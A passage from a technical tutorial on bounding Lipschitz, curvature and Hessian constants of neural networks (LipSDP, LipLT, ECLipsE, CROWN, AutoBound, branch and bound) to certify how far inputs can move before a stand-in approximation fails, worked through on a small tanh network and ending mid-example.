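For W1, whose norm is 3, starting from (1, 0) gives estimates of 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998. Starting from (1, −1), every estimate is 1 in exact arithmetic, because W1 maps that vector to itself. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. If their ratio is 0.99, each round shrinks the component of v along the second singular vector by only about 2% relative to the component along the first.

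A small error per layer becomes a large one in the product. If each of 50 estimates is 1% too low, the product is 39% too low, and a radius computed as δ/L is 65% too large.

A sound certificate therefore needs an upper bound on each norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is one such bound because it also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. For W1 it is √10 ≈ 3.162.

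Gram iteration gives a tighter bound. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) mention it in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* as an efficient way to compute spectral norms. It replaces W by WᵀW, which squares every singular value, so the largest one dominates the sum in the Frobenius norm. The square root of the new Frobenius norm is again an upper bound on ‖W‖. For W1, one round gives a bound of 3.009, and two rounds, with a fourth root, give 3.00006.

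Another option is to increase the power iteration estimate slightly to a number c and check that c²I − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. If the check succeeds, c is at least ‖W‖.

### The exact constant is NP-hard

For a network with one hidden layer, the length of the gradient is a convex function of the activation slopes, so its maximum over slopes between 0 and 1 occurs where every slope is 0 or 1. The small network has four such combinations, with gradient lengths 0, √5, √5 and √2. A network with 100 hidden units has about 10³⁰ combinations.

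*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. No algorithm can therefore do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* lists several exact methods based on mixed-integer programming or branch and bound, all of which take exponential time. For large networks, the practical goal is a good upper bound.

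### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets a better bound by using the fact that activation slopes are never negative. Take two inputs that differ by a vector d. Let a_i be the resulting difference in the value entering hidden unit i, and b_i the difference in the value leaving it. Since the slope lies between 0 and 1, b_i lies between 0 and a_i, and so

b_i(a_i − b_i) ≥ 0.

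With one hidden layer, a = W1d, and the output changes by W2b. Choose a non-negative multiplier t_i for each unit, and suppose that for all vectors d and b

L²‖d‖² − ‖W2b‖² ≥ 2 Σ t_i b_i(a_i − b_i).

The right side is never negative for a b that the network can produce, so ‖W2b‖ ≤ L‖d‖, and L is a valid Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic in d and b, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix inequality. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, the matrix

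[[L²I, −W1ᵀT], [−TW1, 2T − W2ᵀW2]]

must have no negative eigenvalue. L² and the multipliers enter this matrix linearly, so minimizing L² is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find.

The small network is simple enough to solve by hand. Swapping the two hidden units changes nothing essential, so both multipliers can have the same value t. The matrix then splits into one block for the direction (1, 1) and one for (1, −1):

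- Along (1, 1), W1 stretches by 3 and W2 gives zero. The block is [[L², −3t], [−3t, 2t]], which requires L² ≥ 9t/2.
- Along (1, −1), W1 stretches by 1 and W2 by √2. The block is [[L², −t], [−t, 2t − 2]], which requires t > 1 and L² ≥ t²/(2t − 2).

The two requirements meet at t = 9/8, where L² = 81/16 and L = 2.25. This is 0.6% above the true constant, whereas the product is 90% above it.

The remaining gap exists because the matrix inequality is only a sufficient condition (*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, 2026). The inequality has to hold for all pairs of d and b, including pairs that no two inputs produce.

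### An error in the original form

The 2019 version of LipSDP allowed T to have entries off the diagonal. These entries add a term for each pair of units, based on the claim that

(b_i − b_j)((a_i − a_j) − (b_i − b_j)) ≥ 0.

The claim is false. Suppose the inputs of two ReLU units both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The first unit's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0, so the left side is 1 × (0 − 1) = −1.

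On the small network, the mistake produces an unsound bound. The pair term lets T have a different value in each of the two directions. Setting T to nearly 0 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1) satisfies the matrix inequality with L = √2 ≈ 1.41, but the true constant is √5 ≈ 2.24. At the centre (−1, 2), a constant stand-in with tolerance δ = 0.1 would then have a claimed radius of 0.0707. Moving that far along the gradient changes f by 0.156, which exceeds the tolerance.

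Ul Abdeen and colleagues restrict T to a diagonal matrix for this reason, citing counterexamples from Pauli and colleagues. Anyone using older code should check which form it implements. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), for instance, replaces the full matrix with a banded one, which has nonzero entries only near the diagonal. A banded matrix still couples neighbouring units, so the objection applies unless the band is reduced to the diagonal.

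### Why LipSDP scales badly with depth

In a deep network, LipSDP has one multiplier for every hidden unit, and its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Ul Abdeen and colleagues estimate that the time needed to solve such a program grows with the cube of the number of activations, so doubling the depth multiplies the time by eight. Memory use also grows quickly.

Most entries of the matrix are zero, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* uses this to split the large inequality into many small overlapping ones. Wang and colleagues note that the total size of the problem still grows with depth.

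### Faster bounds

Entesari and colleagues use a method called LipLT, which needs only matrix products and norms. It splits each activation into a linear half and a remainder: tanh(z) = z/2 + ψ(z). The slope of ψ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so ψ has the Lipschitz constant 1/2. For one hidden layer this gives

L ≤ ½‖W2W1‖ + ½‖W2‖ ‖W1‖.

The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so it reflects any mismatch between their directions. In the small network, W2W1 = [1, −1], which has norm √2. The bound is therefore √2/2 + 3√2/2 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The method extends to deeper networks, and the result is never larger than the product of the layer norms. The number of norms to compute grows with the square of the depth.

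*ECLipsE* (2024) instead breaks the LipSDP problem into one small semidefinite program per layer. For the first hidden layer, the slope condition implies

‖d‖² ≥ bᵀMb, with M = 2T − TW1W1ᵀT.

Here M is a matrix, not the Hessian constant. If the input moves by at most 1, the change b in the layer's output stays inside an ellipsoid. The product of norms gives only a ball that contains all possible changes, so it loses the information about direction.

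ECLipsE chooses T to make the ellipsoid as narrow as possible in the directions that the next weight matrix stretches. It does this by maximizing the number c for which M − cW2ᵀW2 has no negative eigenvalue. It then passes M to the next layer, where the update becomes 2T − TWM⁻¹WᵀT. After the final layer, L = 1/√c.

With one hidden layer, this is the same problem as LipSDP, and the small network again gives c = 16/81 and L = 2.25. In deeper networks, each T accounts for only the next layer, so the bound can be looser than LipSDP's, though Wang and colleagues report that the two are nearly equally tight in experiments. ECLipsE's running time grows linearly with depth, and its memory use stays constant. If the number of steps needed to solve a program is the cube of its number of units, a network with 20 layers of 100 units takes 8 × 10⁹ steps as a single program but 2 × 10⁷ as 20 small ones,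 which is 400 times fewer.

ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs by setting T = I/‖WM⁻¹Wᵀ‖ at each layer, with M = I at the start. For the small network, T = I/9, which gives L² = 162/17 and L ≈ 3.09. Doubling T would give L = 2.25, so the extra looseness comes entirely from the fixed formula. Wang and colleagues report that the method's memory use and running time are nearly independent of depth in practice, but that its bounds are typically looser than ECLipsE's.

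*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers several other formulas for T. ECLipsE-SN introduces an adjustable factor, and setting it to 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC replaces the spectral norm with sums of absolute values along the rows of the matrix, which are faster to compute. There is no general rule for which formula gives the smallest bound for a particular network, but every bound is valid, so the practical choice is to compute them all and keep the smallest.

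EP-LipSDP keeps LipSDP's optimum but rewrites the matrix inequality as an optimization problem over eigenvalues, which gradient-type methods can solve with much less memory than a standard solver needs. Wang and colleagues rank it as tighter but more demanding than the ECLipsE family.

The bound is still sound if an iterative solver stops early, provided that L is recomputed from the final multipliers. In the small network, stopping at t = 1.12 instead of 1.125 gives a valid bound of 2.286. The smaller bound of 2.25 is not proven at that t.

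| Method | What it computes for the small network | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| product of spectral norms | two norms | 4.243 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | one formula for T | 3.087 |
| LipLT | three norms | 2.828 |
| LipSDP and ECLipsE | a semidefinite program | 2.250 |
| exact constant | four slope combinations | 2.236 |

Replacing the product with LipSDP raises the radius of the constant stand-in from 0.024 to 0.044. All these bounds are global, but *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the layer-by-layer approach to local constants.

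### Curvature, layer by layer

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived the first provable bound on the curvature of a deep network. They start from an exact formula for the Hessian of one output. Only activations bend the function, so the Hessian is a sum with one term per hidden layer:

∇²f = Σ_k B_kᵀ D_k B_k.

B_k is the Jacobian of the values entering the activations of layer k. D_k is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each unit is the second derivative of that unit's activation times the slope of the output with respect to that unit.

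To bound the sum, Singla and Feizi replace ‖B_k‖ by the product of spectral norms up to layer k. They bound the slopes in D_k by multiplying the absolute values of the later weight matrices. With one hidden layer the result is

β ≤ max|σ''| · ‖W1‖² · max_j |W2,j|.

For the small network, the constant is 0.770 × 9 × 1 = 6.93, or exactly 4√3. The network reaches this curvature at (−0.658, 0.658), where both tanh functions bend most sharply and their contributions add, so no smaller global constant is valid.

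The bound is much looser for deeper networks because it contains the squares of spectral-norm products. Singla and Feizi used it to certify how far an MNIST image can move before its label changes. They trained sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer and compared the certified radii with those from CROWN, a method that bounds each activation function between straight lines.

| Layers | Mean radius from the curvature bound | Mean radius from CROWN |
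|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 |

Adding two layers reduced the curvature radius by a factor of more than 100. Penalizing the curvature bound during training raised the four-layer network's radius to 1.05 but lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 97.4%.

Entesari and colleagues generalize the calculation to any composition of functions with Lipschitz Jacobians. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of f(g(x)) is Df(g(x)) Dg(x). Its change between two inputs x and y is

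Df(g(x)) [Dg(x) − Dg(y)] + [Df(g(x)) − Df(g(y))] Dg(y).

The first part is at most L_f β_g ‖x − y‖. In the second, g moves by at most L_g‖x − y‖, so Df changes by at most β_f L_g ‖x − y‖, and multiplying by Dg(y) adds another factor L_g. Hence

β ≤ L_f β_g + β_f L_g².

Applying this from the first layer to the last gives a curvature constant for the whole network. The proof compares Jacobians instead of using second derivatives, so it also covers activations such as ELU with the usual α = 1, whose slope is continuous but has a kink at zero.

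For example, each layer of tanh(2 tanh(2x)) has L = 2 and β = 0.770 × 4 = 3.08. The recursion gives a bound of 2 × 3.08 + 3.08 × 4 = 18.5 on the second derivative, whose actual maximum is about 13.3. The bound is too large because the recursion combines the layers' greatest slopes and curvatures, which do not all occur at the same input.

The bound also depends on how the layers are grouped. For the small network, bounding the hidden and output layers separately gives β ≤ 7.30. Treating them as one block, which Entesari and colleagues also allow, gives β ≤ 6.93 again.

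Entesari and colleagues also prove a version of the recursion for the anchored curvature constant, which is enough for a certificate around x0:

β(x0) ≤ L_f β_g(x0) + ‖Dg(x0)‖ β_f(g(x0)) L_g(x0).

The term ‖Dg(x0)‖ is the actual slope at the centre, which can be far below L_g. Averaged over the test images, the anchored bounds were significantly smaller than the global ones on MNIST networks of several depths.

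### The Lipschitz constant of the Hessian

Entesari and Fazlyab published what they believe is the first practical method for bounding M in a deep network. Let a(x) be the vector of outputs of the layers handled so far, and let F be one unit of the next layer. The Hessian of F(a(x)) is

Daᵀ ∇²F Da + Σ_i ∂_iF ∇²a_i.

To bound its change between two inputs, change one factor at a time and replace the others by their largest possible sizes:

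- A change in ∇²F contributes M_F L_a³.
- Changes in the two copies of Da contribute 2β_F L_a β_a.
- A change in ∂_iF contributes ℓ_i L_a β_{a_i}, where ℓ_i is the Lipschitz constant of ∂_iF.
- A change in ∇²a_i contributes M_{a_i} times the maximum of |∂_iF|.

M for the new unit is at most the first two contributions plus the sum of the last two over all i. The constants of a single unit tanh(w·x + b) come directly from its weights: M_F = 2‖w‖³, β_F = 0.770‖w‖², ℓ_i = 0.770‖w‖ |w_i|, and the maximum of |∂_iF| is |w_i|. The factor 2 in M_F is the largest absolute value of the third derivative of tanh, which occurs at zero.

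With one input and one unit per layer, the sum is M_F L_a³ + 3β_F L_a β_a + L_F M_a. For tanh(2 tanh(2x)) this is 128 + 57 + 32 = 217. The third derivative at zero is −160, so the bound is at most 36% too large.

The recursions for β and M both start from L, so a loose L also makes β and M loose. If the computed L of the earlier layers is ten times too large, the terms β_F L_a² and M_F L_a³ grow by factors of 100 and 1,000. Where these terms dominate, the radii √(2δ/β) and (6δ/M)^(1/3) each shrink by a factor of ten, just like δ/L. Higher-order stand-ins are less sensitive to errors in β and M, but they lose this advantage when the errors come from L. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore compute L with LipLT before computing the other two constants.

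For the last two layers, they again recommend a single block. The small network is one such block, with gradient Aσ'(W1x), where A = W1ᵀ diag(1, −1). Their simpler formula multiplies the largest absolute value of tanh's third derivative, the spectral norms of A and W1, and the largest row length of W1, giving M ≤ 2 × 3 × 3 × √5 ≈ 40.2. The tighter formula treats the entries of the Hessian as one long vector and gives 2 × 3 × √41 ≈ 38.4.

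A direct calculation does slightly better. The third derivative of the small network along a direction u of length 1 is

σ'''(z1)(w1·u)³ − σ'''(z2)(w2·u)³,

where w1 = (2, 1) and w2 = (1, 2) are the rows of W1, and z1 and z2 are the values entering the two tanh functions. M is the largest absolute value of this expression over all inputs and directions. Since |σ'''| ≤ 2, it is at most 2(|w1·u|³ + |w2·u|³). The maximum is at u = (1, 1)/√2, where both products equal 3/√2, so M ≤ 27√2 ≈ 38.2. Using this value instead of 40.2 raises the radius (6δ/M)^(1/3) of the quadratic stand-in, which at the centre (0, 0) is simply x1 − x2 because the Hessian is zero there, from 0.246 to 0.250.

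Even 38.2 is well above the exact constant, because it ignores the signs of the terms. The third derivative of tanh ranges from −2 to 2/3, and the small network subtracts one tanh from the other. So when w1·u and w2·u are both positive, the two terms cannot both reach their maximum size with the same sign. Taking the signs into account gives M ≈ 26.7 and a radius of 0.282.

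## Tightening the constants inside a chosen ball

A global constant must hold at every input, including those where the network is far steeper or more curved than it is near the centre. The certificate only requires a constant that holds inside its own ball, and this local constant can be much smaller. But calculating the radius from a local curvature constant β is circular, because r = √(2δ/β) depends on β, and we cannot compute a local β until we have chosen r.

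Ignoring the circularity leads to unsound certificates. In the small network, the curvature within 0.02 of the centre (0, 0) is at most 0.80. Putting β = 0.80 into the formula gives a radius of 0.50, but the linear approximation x1 − x2 already violates the tolerance at a distance of 0.374, because the curvature exceeds 0.80 farther from the centre.

### Propose a radius, then test it

The solution is to choose the ball first:

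1. Propose a radius R.
2. Compute a constant β(R) that holds for every input within R of the centre.
3. Accept R if β(R)R²/2 ≤ δ, and reject it otherwise.
4. Try the midpoint between the largest accepted radius and the smallest rejected one, and repeat until the two are close enough.

For a constant stand-in, a radius R passes the test if L(R)R ≤ δ, and for a quadratic one, if M(R)R³/6 ≤ δ. Passing proves that R is valid, because the constant holds throughout the ball, but an R that fails may still be valid, since a tighter constant might pass. The global radius is a good starting point because it always passes if the local formula never gives a larger constant than the global one.

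In the small network, each value entering a tanh has a gradient of length √5, so it stays between −√5R and √5R inside the ball. The second derivative of tanh has absolute value 2 tanh|z|(1 − tanh²z), which is zero at z = 0 and rises to its maximum of 0.770 at |z| = 0.658. Replacing 0.770 in the global curvature bound with this absolute value at z = √5R gives β(R).

| Proposed R | β(R) | Error bound β(R)R²/2 | Result |
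|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1700 | 5.67 | 0.082 | accept |
| 0.2000 | 6.22 | 0.124 | reject |
| 0.1850 | 5.97 | 0.102 | reject |
| 0.1775 | 5.82 | 0.092 | accept |
| 0.1813 | 5.90 | 0.097 | accept |

The search gives a radius of 0.183, compared with 0.170 from the global constant. The gain is small because the curvature bound at the edge of the ball is already 86% of its global maximum.

The local constant increases the radius more at other centres. At (1, 1), both hidden values are 3, where tanh is nearly flat, so the local constant gives a radius of 0.42, while the global one still gives 0.170.

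The certificate now depends on the hidden activations at the centre x0 as well as the weights. These activations depend on the biases, which cancel out of the global bounds, so we have to run the network at x0 to find them. Ignoring the biases can make a bound much too loose. For example, the function tanh(x) − tanh(x + b) is constant when b = 0, but has a slope close to 1 at x = 0 when b = 10. The weights are the same in both cases, so any bound that uses only the weights, such as LipSDP, has to assume the worst biases and must be at least about 1 for both. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* proves that changing only the biases of a tanh or ReLU network can move its true Lipschitz constant from zero to a value proportional to the number of hidden units.

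A global constant takes one calculation per network. A local one takes a new calculation for every centre and every proposed R.

### Intervals for the hidden values

In a deeper network, finding the range of each hidden value requires bound propagation, which in its simplest form uses intervals. In the first layer, each value before activation differs from its value at x0 by at most R times the Euclidean norm of its row of weights. Tanh and ReLU never decrease, so applying them to the ends of an interval gives the interval of the output. If the outputs of a layer have midpoints m and half-widths h, the values entering the next layer have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

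These ranges are sound but often loose, because interval arithmetic treats the units as independent. For R = 0.1, both hidden values of the small network lie within ±0.224, so both tanh outputs lie within ±0.220 and their difference within ±0.440. The true output never exceeds 0.141 in this ball. Reaching 0.440 would require one hidden value to be 0.224 while the other is −0.224, which happens only at the input (0.224, −0.224), more than 3R from the centre. For the constant stand-in, intervals certify a radius of 0.022, smaller than the 0.024 from the product of spectral norms.

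The looseness of interval bounds compounds with depth. In a layer of 100 units with independent random weights of standard deviation 0.1, the absolute values in each row add up to about 8, while the spectral norm is about 2. If we ignore the activations, five such layers can widen an interval by a factor of about 33,000, but can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 32.

### Straight lines around each activation

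*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes CROWN, which tracks how the hidden values depend on the input.

The first step is to bound each activation between two straight lines over the range of its input z. On positive inputs, tanh bends downward, so any tangent lies above the curve and the line joining the two ends of the range lies below it. On negative inputs, the tangent lies below the curve and the joining line lies above it. If the range contains zero, the upper line usually starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point to the right of zero, while the lower line usually starts at the right end and is tangent to the left of zero. For a ReLU whose range runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line can be az for any a between 0 and 1. CROWN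 picks a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

Next, to bound the output from above, we replace each unit in the last hidden layer by its upper line if its output weight is positive, and by its lower line if the weight is negative. The bound is now a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution back to the input gives a linear function a·x + c. Its maximum over the ball is a·x0 + c plus R times the dual norm of a.

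The method needs ranges to set the lines in each layer, so it bounds the first hidden layer, then the second, and so on, going back to the input each time. For m layers of n units, the work grows as m²n³.

In the small network with R = 0.32, the hidden values lie within ±0.716, and tanh(z) is within 0.0242 of 0.892z. Since f is the difference of two tanh terms, f(x) is within 0.0484 of 0.892(x1 − x2). The stand-in x1 − x2 differs from 0.892(x1 − x2) by at most 0.108 × √2 × 0.32 = 0.0489. The total error is at most 0.0973, so R = 0.32 passes. Bisection gives a radius of 0.323, which is 87% of the true radius.

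This is much better than the 0.183 from local curvature, for two reasons. The curvature calculation uses intervals, which let both second derivatives reach their worst values at once. At R = 0.1775 it bounds the curvature by 5.82, while a numerical search finds a maximum of about 2.2. The Taylor bound also applies the largest curvature in the ball everywhere, including at the centre, where the curvature is zero. Even the exact maximum curvature at each R would give a radius of only about 0.254. The lines avoid both losses because the terms in z1 and z2 combine into x1 − x2 before the maximum is taken.

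Zhang and colleagues faced the same circularity in CROWN, because the slopes and intercepts of the lines depend on the radius. They also used binary search, to find a radius within which the label is certified not to change. On a seven-layer ReLU network for CIFAR-10 with 1,024 units per layer, CROWN certified a mean Euclidean radius of 0.075, compared with 0.0041 for Fast-Lip, which uses local Lipschitz constants, and 0.059 for an earlier method that forced the upper and lower lines to be parallel. CROWN took about 22 seconds per image on one processor core.

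The lines generally do not touch f at the centre, which is one weakness of using them. In the example, they allow an error of 0.0484 at (0, 0), where the stand-in is exact. Sharifi and Fazlyab give this difference as their reason for using Taylor bounds, which match the value and gradient at x0.

### Ranges for slopes

The ranges of the hidden values also limit the slopes of the activations. The slope of tanh is smallest at the end of the range farther from zero. It is largest at the nearer end, unless the range contains zero, in which case the largest slope is 1. These limits can replace the global range of 0 to 1 in the Lipschitz bounds.

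For the constant stand-in in the small network, a ball of radius R = 0.069 keeps the hidden values within ±0.155, so both slopes s1 and s2 lie between 0.976 and 1. Each component of the gradient (2s1 − s2, s1 − 2s2) is then at most 1.024 in absolute value. The Lipschitz constant in the ball is therefore at most 1.449, and the output moves by less than 0.1. The exact global constant certifies a radius of only 0.045. This calculation also works for ReLU networks because it needs no second derivative.

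*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* builds such slope ranges into the layer-by-layer semidefinite programs of ECLipsE. At each layer it

- runs the network at the centre to get the hidden values there;
- bounds the Lipschitz constant from the input to each unit, using the matrix M passed on from the previous layers;
- multiplies each of these constants by R to get the unit's range;
- converts the ranges into slope limits and uses them to compute the next M.

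The first layer's ranges need no slope limits, so each step relies only on bounds already proved. The constants for all units in a layer are the square roots of the diagonal entries of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, and computing them takes little extra work. The paper also proves that narrower slope ranges never worsen the optimal LipSDP bound.

For tanh on a range from a to b, the paper gives the largest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)), which is wrong when a < 0 < b. On the range from −1 to 1, the formula gives 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1. The paper's general rule, which takes the largest slope anywhere in the range, is correct.

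In the experiments, a 30-layer network with 128 units per layer and leaky ReLU activations (slope 0.01 below zero and 1 above) had a product of spectral norms of 3.07 × 10¹⁰. With δ = 0.1, that product gives a constant stand-in a certified radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹². The gradient norm at the centre was only 0.0015. The researchers computed local bounds for balls of radius 5, 1/5, 1/25 and so on. The bound from the tightest version of the method dropped sharply at radius 1/25 and approached the gradient norm in smaller balls. The bound from a faster version, with one multiplier per layer, dropped at radius 1/125.

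A sharp drop is possible because a leaky ReLU has a fixed slope on each side of zero. When no range in the network contains zero, the network is linear throughout the ball and its Lipschitz constant equals the Jacobian norm at the centre. In a slightly larger ball, a few uncertain slopes in early layers widen the ranges in later layers, which makes more slopes uncertain. With a constant of 0.0015, the output would move by at most 0.00006 over a distance of 1/25. The largest accepted R may therefore be the point where the bound jumps, with most of the tolerance still unused.

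The improvement is smaller for trained networks. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 ELU units, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian, the product of norms was 236. The researchers computed local constants at 20 test images for eight ball sizes between 1/256 and 1/2, and used them to certify a radius around each image within which the label would not change. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times the one obtained from the product of norms.

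### Ranges for curvature

Sharifi and Fazlyab apply the same idea to the Hessian. They find the range of each hidden value with intervals or CROWN and bound the activation's second derivative on that range. With one hidden layer, the Hessian is a sum of one matrix per unit, each multiplied by the unit's second derivative and output weight. Choosing the largest possible multiplier for every unit gives a matrix that bounds the Hessian from above, and the smallest gives one that bounds it from below. The two bounds can differ greatly at a centre where the activations bend in a known direction.

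Deeper networks need a bound on the Jacobian of every hidden layer. Sharifi and Fazlyab obtain these bounds from a local version of LipLT, which splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For slopes between 0 and 1, the best linear part has slope 1/2, the midpoint, but the midpoint can be a poor choice when the slope range differs between units. In their example with two hidden units, the slopes lie between 0.2 and 0.8 for one unit and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other. The product of norms gives a bound of 6.22, while splitting at the midpoints gives a looser bound of 6.56. They therefore use half of each unit's largest slope, which gives 6.09 and is never worse than the product. The best possible split gives 5.96.

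### Intervals for the Taylor remainder

Another way to bound a Taylor remainder is to compute an interval for the highest derivative over the whole region. Streeter and Dillon's AutoBound algorithm usually gives a tighter bound by extending Taylor-mode automatic differentiation, which computes Taylor coefficients by applying each operation in a formula to polynomials instead of numbers. AutoBound makes the last coefficient an interval that accounts for all the higher-order terms.

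Take exp(x²) at x0 = 0.2 on the region from −0.5 to 0.5, and write s = x − 0.2. The inner function is v = x² = 0.04 + 0.4s + s², and v lies between 0 and 0.25. On that range, a known bound for exp gives

exp(v) ∈ 1.0408 + 1.0408(v − 0.04) + [0.51353, 0.55883](v − 0.04)².

Substituting v − 0.04 = 0.4s + s² produces terms up to s⁴. Since s lies between −0.7 and 0.3, s³ is between −0.7s² and 0.3s², and s⁴ is between 0 and 0.49s². Moving both terms into the s² coefficient gives the interval [0.81728, 1.5382], which certifies a radius of 0.255 for the tangent line at δ = 0.1.

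The interval depends on the region, so the propose-and-test procedure applies here too. Using the region from 0.2 − R to 0.2 + R and bisecting on R raises the certified radius to 0.277, within 0.001 of the true radius.

The function x³ around zero shows why this gives a tighter interval than bounding the top derivative. On the region from −ε to ε, half the second derivative is 3x, so the derivative method gives a remainder of [−3ε, 3ε]x². But x³ is x times x², so the remainder is in [−ε, ε]x², which is one third as wide. The derivative method uses the extreme value of the second derivative along the whole path from the centre, while the actual remainder depends on an average that gives more weight to values near the centre. Streeter and Dillon prove that, for a polynomial with terms above degree k, AutoBound's interval multiplying the kth power is at least k + 1 times narrower than the derivative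 method's in the limit of small regions.

For exp(x)/(2 + x) at zero on the region from −1 to 1, AutoBound gives a coefficient interval of [−0.14, 0.70] for x², while the derivative method gives [−2.64, 4.04]. The tighter interval raises the certified radius of the tangent line at δ = 0.1 from 0.16 to 0.38, even without shrinking the region. AutoBound also handles functions with many inputs.

### Splitting the region

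A bound that is too loose on a large region may be tight enough on small pieces of it. Branch and bound uses this to find the maximum of a function J over a box. Sharifi and Fazlyab describe the loop:

1. Compute an upper and a lower bound on the maximum of J in each box.
2. Take the largest upper bound as the overall upper bound, and the largest lower bound as the overall lower bound.
3. If the two differ by more than a chosen precision, split the box with the largest upper bound in two and repeat.

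The overall upper bound is valid no matter when the loop stops. To certify a stand-in, we run the loop on f − g and on g − f. We can stop as soon as both upper bounds are at most δ or we find an input whose error exceeds δ. Such an input proves that R is too large, whereas a failed test with a single bound doesn't show whether it is.

Tighter bounds need fewer boxes but can take longer to compute. On a small controller with two inputs, Sharifi and Fazlyab compared several bounds inside the same loop. CROWN needed one box and took 3.3 seconds, while their first-order Taylor bound needed 3.5 boxes on average but took only 0.04 seconds. Choosing where to split involves the same trade-off. In a longer run on this system, always cutting the longest side took 0.52 seconds, while testing every side and keeping the best took 1.74 seconds for about the same number of boxes.

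Better Lipschitz constants can reduce the total running time, even when they take longer to compute. A larger test used a tanh network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and three outputs, which steers a simulated quadrotor around two obstacles. At a precision of 0.01, the loop needed 1.67 million boxes and 711 seconds with constants from the product of norms, 0.93 million boxes and 375 seconds with LipLT, and 0.46 million boxes and 181 seconds with LipSDP. Computing the LipSDP constants took 7.4 of the 181 seconds. On the two-input controller, however, computing them took 0.8 seconds, longer than the entire run with LipLT.

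In Entesari and Fazlyab's quadrotor test, which covered ten time steps of flight, adding second-order information cut the number of boxes by a factor of 7.6 at a precision of 0.01 and 3.7 at 0.001. Running time fell by a factor of 2.9 at 0.01 but hardly changed at 0.001.

The time per box explains the difference. The first-order method took about 0.35 milliseconds per box at both precisions. The second-order method took 0.91 milliseconds at the coarser precision and 1.22 at the finer one, because it computes a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue for each box. At the finer precision, the extra time per box almost cancels the benefit of using fewer boxes. The implementation ran on ordinary processors, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect graphics processors to speed it up considerably.

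Their algorithm computes L, β and M once, before any splitting. Only the value, gradient and Hessian at the centre change from box to box. Recomputing the constants for every box would tighten the bounds but take more time per box.

### Where local bounds stop helping

As the ball grows, the ranges of the hidden values widen until they include the worst slopes and curvatures. In the small network this happens at R = 0.294, where the hidden values can reach 0.658 and the local curvature constant equals the global one. For δ above 0.30, the local constant at this centre gives no larger radius than the global one. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* recommends global methods for large regions because they take less computation and give nearly the same bound.

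*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* notes that a local Lipschitz constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time if the radius is small enough, although computing the exact global constant is NP-hard. It also notes that bound propagation becomes uninformative on large domains. A high tolerance calls for a larger ball, so it can be harder to exploit than a low one.

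Depth shrinks the ball in which local bounds are useful, because each layer adds slack to the ranges passed to the next. Splitting can remove the slack, but the amount of computation grows quickly. In one test by Sharifi and Fazlyab on small tanh networks with two inputs, going from one hidden layer to three increased their method's running time by a factor of 950.

The number of inputs limits splitting even more. Halving every side of a box creates 4 smaller boxes when the network has two inputs, 64 when it has six and about 10²³⁶ when it has 784. Branch and bound over the inputs is therefore practical for controllers but not for images, unless the certificate only has to cover changes along a few chosen directions.

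## Certifying one network as a stand-in for another

A Taylor polynomial becomes less accurate as the input moves away from the centre. Another network can also stand in for f, such as a copy of f with rounded weights. The rounded copy's error depends mainly on how much the weights changed, so one certificate can cover a large ball or even the whole input domain.

### Adding up the errors of the layers

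Suppose f and g have the same number of layers. On the same input x, let a_i be the values leaving layer i of f, let b_i be those leaving layer i of g, and let e_i = ‖a_i − b_i‖. Layer i's own error ε_i is the largest difference between f_i and g_i when both receive the same values, taken over all values that layer i of f can receive. L_i is a Lipschitz constant of g_i. Inserting g_i(a_{i−1}) between the two outputs gives

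e_i ≤ ‖f_i(a_{i−1}) − g_i(a_{i−1})‖ + ‖g_i(a_{i−1}) − g_i(b_{i−1})‖ ≤ ε_i + L_i e_{i−1}.

Both networks start from x, so e_0 = 0. Three layers then give

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε_1 L_2 L_3 + ε_2 L_3 + ε_3.

The output error is at most the sum of each layer's own error multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves this theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

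If rounding or pruning changes a layer's weight matrix by ΔW and the activation's slope is at most 1, then the layer's own error ε_i is at most ‖ΔW‖ times the largest norm of the layer's input. If a polynomial replaces an activation, each unit's own error is the largest gap between the two functions over that unit's range. Both bounds require ranges for the hidden values, which bound propagation provides.

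For example, take one unit per layer and round the weights:

f(x) = 1.52 tanh(1.97 tanh(2.04x)), g(x) = 1.5 tanh(2 tanh(2x)).

The table covers all inputs within 0.4 of the centre x0 = 0.

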